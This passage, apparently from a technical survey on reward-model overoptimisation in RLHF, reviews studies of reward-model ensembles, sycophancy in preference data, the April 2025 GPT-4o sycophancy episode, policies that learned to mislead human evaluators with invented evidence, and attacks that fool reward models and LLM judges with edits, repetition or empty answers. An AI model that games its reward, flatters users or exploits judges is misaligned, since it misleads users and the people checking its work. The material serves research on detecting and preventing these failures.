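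Similarly, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less alike as reinforcement learning continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds.

### Which ensembles worked better

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used a larger T5 reward model to score the resulting policies. The table shows the average helpfulness scores of policies trained against the smallest reward models, where each ensemble's reward was the mean of its members' rewards.

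| KL penalty coefficient | Average single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three rewards did about equally well under the strongest of these penalties. As the penalty weakened, the single reward models failed first. The ensemble with different pretraining seeds kept most of its gains, though it also did worse at the weakest penalty. This supports the strong form of the principle, because the harder-to-fool reward produced a better policy and allowed more optimisation.

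Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not always have an advantage over those with different fine-tuning seeds. In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the two kinds nearly tied when they averaged their members' scores, though both clearly beat single reward models. In best-of-64 sampling on the same task, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% with different pretraining seeds. Averaging usually did as well as any other way of combining scores, and taking the lowest score was generally a poor choice.

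The judge in these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, as a judge. It also rated policies trained with ensembles above those trained with single reward models, but its ratings showed more cases where the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

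### Mistakes that every member shared

Ensembles did not prevent several forms of reward hacking, even when their members had different pretraining seeds. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists when the reward came from the ensemble, and the same was true for three of its five members used alone. Counting lists in the training data would not have predicted this increase.

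With the ensemble, Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. For news summaries, every reward model in the ensemble rewarded short texts with few numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article. Ensembles helped little on this task.

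Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move the policy into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way, so their agreement makes the reward look reliable when it is not.

These findings are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, probably mainly because the labels differed. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and score the results, so copying its biases was not penalised. The label noise they added was random, whereas human comparisons can contain consistent mistakes that every ensemble member learns.

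All the reward models in Coste's ensembles came from one pretrained model, so the experiments could not show how much of the models' agreement came from shared pretraining. Eisenstein was able to test this, and found that such ensembles are usually weaker than ensembles of separately pretrained models. The choice of ensemble therefore can't by itself explain why Coste's results were better.

The training procedures also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL penalty. Coste and colleagues tracked scores during training, when a policy may not yet have learned to exploit all the weaknesses in its reward.

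### What a very large ensemble can achieve

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ensembles that use the mean of their members' scores. It assumes that all rewards are bounded and that the members are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. It proves that as the number of members n increases, the true reward of the best policy for the ensemble approaches that of the best policy for the members' expected score, with a gap that shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

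The proof shows that two rewards with similar scores on the starting policy's answers lead to policies with similar true reward. Averaging n independent members brings the ensemble's scores close to their expected value. If the members' errors average zero for every answer, that expected value is the true reward, and the resulting policy approaches the ideal one. But if the members share a bias, the resulting policy approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

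The earlier two-feature example shows the difference. Its learned reward was 0.8q + 0.4ℓ, for quality q and length ℓ, and its true reward was q − ℓ². Suppose repeated training runs produce different weights on length, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5, a policy trained against the reward from one run gains 0.6 in true reward on average. Averaging the rewards from five runs raises the average gain to 0.89, but averaging an unlimited number raises it only to 0.96. A reward with no weight on length would give 1.6.

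The theorem is less useful for predicting how well a small ensemble will work. Its bound includes a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With scores between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is nearly 5 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for an ensemble of five.

Disagreement can't reveal the shared bias either. If every member overrates confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if the members had no such bias and confident answers deserved the extra point. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without further assumptions, no calculation from the members' scores alone can identify an error they all share.

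### Where shared errors come from

Changing the pretraining seed keeps the model design, the source of the text and much else the same, so using different model families may offer more variety. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families of language models. The Llama-based models favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about communion, such as care for others. More preference data reduced the difference, but one pair still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour answers written by their own base model or related models, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

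An ensemble that mixes families could average out some of these biases, but its members may still learn from the same comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on one dataset and found that they often relied on skewed features more than the human preferences in that dataset warranted. Ensembles that need less compute may have even less variety. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one network. This reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model, but any error in the network's representation of an answer affects all three scores.

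### Recent experiments

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of reward models from several families, using a separate reward model as the standard. A panel of four reduced the variance of the error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would. The true number may be higher, because any error in the standard looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

They also tested five judges on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. Picking the attempt with the highest mean score across the five judges, out of 32 per problem, gave a correct answer for 10% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge chosen in advance. That difference could be due to chance. The ensemble's advantage over the average single judge was 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other aggregation rule was reliably better than the mean. The model writing the answers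 was very weak, and for most problems none of its 32 attempts was correct.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones of about the same total size. The ensemble averaged its models' rewards and subtracted a penalty for variance among them. The table shows how often a separate judge preferred each policy's answers to human-written ones. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

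| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

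On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble avoided most or all of the decline caused by the single reward model, but the policy ended up about where it started. On summaries, the ensemble was worse in all four comparisons. The smaller size of its members may be part of the reason, though larger members did not help in the Pythia 1B case. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run.

A more varied ensemble failed in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer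 or stating that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged evaluations by the policy and by three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy found solution templates that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of training prompts limited the loss of accuracy to a slight decline, and showing it on 10% kept accuracy stable.

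## Answers that persuade people without being right

More comparisons, larger reward models and ensembles all make the learned reward match labellers' choices more closely. This helps only when labellers choose the better answer. If an answer persuades people without being right, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still score the answer too highly. The best-studied example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when they should be corrected.

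### When the labels themselves are wrong

Developers can discover that a reward model has accidentally learned to favour long answers by comparing its choices with people's. But this comparison won't expose a model that favours flattering answers over correct ones if people have the same preference.

Collecting more labels per pair can make the error more likely. Suppose five people judge the same pair independently and the majority decides. If each has a 75% chance of picking the true answer, the majority is right 90% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

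Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised reward model with unlimited data and capacity. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and compare an answer that agrees with the belief to one that corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. If the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

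Suppose labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in every such pair. The reward model then learns to score agreement about 0.41 points higher than correction (log(0.6/0.4)). A policy that initially agreed with the false belief in 20% of its answers would agree in 36% after training with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5, and in 94% with a coefficient of 0.1. Averaging several reward models trained on these labels would not help, since each would learn the same 0.41-point difference.

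Strong preferences count for more than weak ones in this average. If labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but has a slightly lower average score than correction. The average score predicts the effect of weak optimisation, but strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few very persuasive falsehoods can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average. If the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

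Labellers might prefer agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. Shared false beliefs should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic policies than labels from independent people.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias toward answers that match the user's beliefs in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd-workers' choices published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression used the results to predict which answer the crowd-worker chose. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained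 on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The rates of choosing the agreeing answer are probably higher than they would be for ordinary answers, because the researchers used a reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096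 samples.

Best-of-n sampling against Claude 2's reward model, with up to 32 samples, made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning against the same reward model, however, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often and increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it.

A later experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggests why the effects can differ. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, so the overall effect depends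 on the mix of questions.

Agreeing with a user is often appropriate, so these scores do not show whether the labellers were wrong to prefer it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to grade both how valid users' claims were and how strongly each answer supported them. The table covers HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose annotators were in five countries. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

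| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, both answers were equally agreeable. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the common explanation that people simply like flattery. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is an exception. Voters there judge answers to their own prompts, as Shapira's conjecture requires, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

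Reward models can also learn sycophancy by accident, as a spurious feature. If users in the training data are mostly right, labellers can have good reasons to prefer answers that agree with them, but the reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general. Adding comparisons in which the user is wrong can fix this if labellers choose the answer that corrects the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data this way, but they did not train any model on the preference labels from the three datasets.

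### Labels from AI judges

AI judges can make the same error if their instructions encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Each value also had a second rubric that favoured its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric favouring social harmony included an instruction to prefer answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

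They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each rubric for 1,000 steps. The policies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers when the rubric emphasised the value and in 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The rate was higher with the emphasising rubric for all 20 values, and the average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 at the end. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

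### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the labels alone and subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

β is the KL penalty coefficient, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the starting policy, the one trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training produces. In the example with 60% labels, λ is 0.41, which cancels the undeserved lead exactly.

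The penalty is hard to apply because developers need to know which beliefs are false and need a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality, even when an answer only implies its position. The policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

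### Policies that became more convincing

Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, but training might also make wrong answers more convincing to evaluators with no stake in them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

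For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This flawed reward correlated with human verdicts more strongly than actual correctness did (0.59 against 0.49), and almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

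Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The last column of the table covers questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
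|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained reading policies made more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

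The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so the policy could not learn to answer correctly from them. The reward models were not given the passage, so their scores could not reflect whether an answer was correct.

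Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer Llama model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward. In the programming experiment, training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if it explained most of the effect.

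Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that many companies also truncate text in training, and that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some evaluation, but the original paper presented the setup as standard. The reading experiment is better evidence of what happens when nobody can check the answer than of what RLHF normally does. The programming experiment is stronger evidence that policies learn to exploit people's habits, because its reward closely matched how people judged.

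### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is a clearer example of wrong labels. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began returning users to an earlier version the next day.

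OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the changes' effects.

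Before the release, the model generally did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

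The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people reward flattery in the moment, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the trial. The experts had less data, but they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, and their doubts turned out to be justified.

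OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some models early, and base feedback more on long-term satisfaction.

### Current measurements

Recent models do well on the older kind of factual test for sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used probes in which a user states an opinion, challenges a correct answer or relies on a false premise. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, had sycophancy rates at or near zero, though the samples were small. The probes are now so easy that they can't distinguish between such models.

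Sycophancy remains in conversations where the right answer is harder to establish. Anthropic's classifier detected it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for spirituality.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. It counted the considerations for and against a participant's position in each model's first answer. On average, every model gave more considerations for the position than against it, and newer models were neither better nor worse than older ones. These counts do not establish how much of the support was undeserved.

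Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests do account for whether the claim is valid. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% of answers when the model had no information about the user. Adding a one-paragraph user profile just before the question raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the profiles and questions were synthetic, these figures are useful for comparing models under pressure, but not for estimating how often real users encounter the problem.

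### Whether better-informed evaluators would repair the labels

If labels are wrong because evaluators lack time or knowledge, helping the evaluators should make the labels more accurate. Wen and colleagues tested the ideal case by rewarding policies for actual correctness. Correctness rose, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Developers do not have the correct answers for most tasks, so the practical question is whether AI assistance can make human labels more accurate.

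In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared AI and human fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant. The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, with 71.3% accuracy against the AI's 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them evidence from the AI's web searches raised it to 91.3%.

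Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing them only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This advantage disappeared as people gained practice, and help that steered them more strongly toward an answer became harmful.

Another favourable result comes from legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either reviewers or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt them.

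Other studies found that AI assistance helps least when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People who answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern.

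*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, across 3,957 questions, groups of evaluators were right 62.5% of the time without help and 61.7% when they saw a list of the model's candidate answers. With the list, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it had got right. A second method, which split questions into parts but usually filled in the model's answers in advance, raised the average to 64.5% but caused a similar fall on the model's mistakes. Evaluators were also worse at recognising unsafe plans for AI agents when they had help, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the parts. These comparisons were observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

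Such errors are especially harmful in labels for a reward model. If the assistant and the policy come from similar models and tend to make the same mistakes, assistance could raise the labels' average accuracy while making evaluators more likely to approve the policy's wrong answers, which training would then reinforce. None of these four studies trained a policy on the assisted labels, so they do not measure the size of this effect. An assistant that supplies evidence without a verdict reduces the risk, and so might a second model that argues against the first, as in debate.

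## Training judges against an opponent

Researchers have tried two ways to make a reward signal withstand an opponent. One is to attack a reward model in advance and retrain it on the answers that fooled it. The other is to have a second model give the judge arguments against the policy's answers. Both approaches treat the policy as an attacker, which tests a reward harder than measuring its average accuracy does.

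### Why a policy resembles an attacker

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applied the idea to learned rewards. A model that maximises such a reward "would be incentivized to find and exploit any errors" in it, so the paper urged developers to make learned rewards robust and test them regularly for loopholes. The model need not intend to cheat, because training favours answers that the reward overrates.

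*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, extends the argument to any model that helps train another. It rates the risk of exploitation as high for reward models and debate, because fooling the helper raises the main model's reward. The risk is lower in imitation learning, where the main model only copies examples.

The essay is also pessimistic about the remedy. Researchers described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013, and nearly a decade later the best classifiers were still vulnerable to them. One leading defence guaranteed 77.8% accuracy against very small changes to an image, while the best classifier scored 91% on unaltered images. The guarantee fell to 54.6% for somewhat larger changes that people still could not see. Highly skilled systems are vulnerable too. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent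 that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The essay gives a 35% chance that nobody will ever solve the problem.

A reward model may not need to meet such a high standard. The essay concedes that the adversary in training might be only "a relatively stupid optimization process". The KL penalty also makes mistakes matter less on text that the starting policy is very unlikely to write. If an overrated answer has probability p under the starting policy, it dominates the best policy's answers only when its undeserved lead exceeds about β log(1/p). With β = 0.1, an answer with probability one in a million needs a lead of 1.4 points, while a string of random tokens with probability e⁻²⁰⁰ needs 20.

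### Finding the answers that fool a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for overrated answers. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, with scores on a common scale. It trains a separate policy, the attacker, with the reward

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) minus a large constant otherwise

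T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to prompt x, and λ is between 8 and 12. The attacker must first write answers that the target scores above average. After that, it increases its reward mainly by lowering the second model's score. An answer that gets a high score from the target and a very low one from the second model is probably a bad answer that the target overrates. The large λ matters because two reward models can also give different scores to a good answer. When the two models had equal weights, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

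Bukharin and colleagues keep only the attacker's answers whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Each becomes the rejected answer in a new training pair, and an above-average answer from the starting policy becomes the preferred one, so nobody has to label the pair. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

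The method relies on disagreement being a sign of low quality, an assumption Bukharin and colleagues checked with a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among the starting policy's. An ensemble that penalises disagreement may therefore mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary answers.

They also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often people judged an answer worse than an ordinary one even though the reward model scored it higher. The last column is for a policy trained against the reward model in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

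| Reward model | Weakness found by the attacker | Attacker | Overtrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Missing punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Ordinary training exposed far fewer failures than the dedicated attacker did. In a similar test with a gold model, the overtrained policy's answers were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. A reward model can therefore have severe weaknesses that a particular training run never exploits.

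Repairing those weaknesses still helped. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues' RRM, which borrows answers from other prompts, also performed well but was less stable. When a gold model scored the policies, the new reward models raised the best score during training only slightly, and their main benefit was that the score fell less afterwards.

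Each round of attack and retraining used about as much computation as a full ordinary RLHF run, so two rounds raised the total from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar. Like an ensemble, the method misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

### Whether protection extends to new attacks

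A reward model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on 100 prompts for which every reward model in the study initially ranked the preferred answer first. Three of their attacks edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps and succeeded if its score rose above the preferred answer's. A fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeded if that answer's score rose. The table shows the success rates.

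| Reward model training | Simple character and word edits | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps suggested by a language model | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

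The combined training did not include swaps suggested by a language model, so the column for those swaps is the best test of protection against a new attack. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time, but it needed 83 steps on average instead of 49, which may be enough to slow down a policy that is learning to fool the reward model. The reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

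Policies trained against the combined reward model stayed closer to their starting point. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred their answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. A more heavily hardened reward model was worse than the ordinary one at predicting held-out preferences, yet it also produced better policies. These gains are small, but they support the strong form of the principle, because better accuracy cannot explain the result for the heavily hardened model.

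*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that trains a "hacker" to exploit a reward model and an "auditor" to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. It reports that a hacker that learned only to game coding tasks also became 22.5% more sycophantic, and that an auditor trained in one domain could detect exploits in others.

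Known kinds of hacking still fool current reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one, and found severe failures on some of the 13 hacking patterns covered. It also proposes a repair that finds directions in a model's internal representation associated with hacked answers and removes them from the final scoring layer, without retraining.

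### Judges that approve empty answers

A language-model judge often sees a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this setup when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept approving them.

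They then gave various judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. The table shows how often the judges approved them across five sets of questions, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
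| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To make the added examples, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. None of the ten test responses was among these examples, so the protection extended to new inputs, although some test responses closely resembled the training examples. Agreement with human verdicts stayed about the same. Most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model came from training on the 160,000 ordinary verdicts, and the added examples removed most of the remaining errors on the test responses.

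Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined accuracy and resistance better than those with 32 or 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate at which the 72B model was fooled to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's rate to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped much more on mathematics, where the judge can often compare two final answers, than on general reasoning.

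### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Debate changes what the judge sees rather than the judge itself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 to train models by having them argue against each other before a judge, hoping that each would expose flaws the judge would miss. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved evaluators' accuracy.

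*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate protects a judge during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A solver answers a mathematics problem at about the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A critic argues against the solution. A judge then reads both the solution and the criticism and decides whether the final answer is correct.

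One policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, is trained in both roles, with a different prompt for each. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. It can solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself, slightly more than the policy at the start of training, but the policy soon overtakes it.

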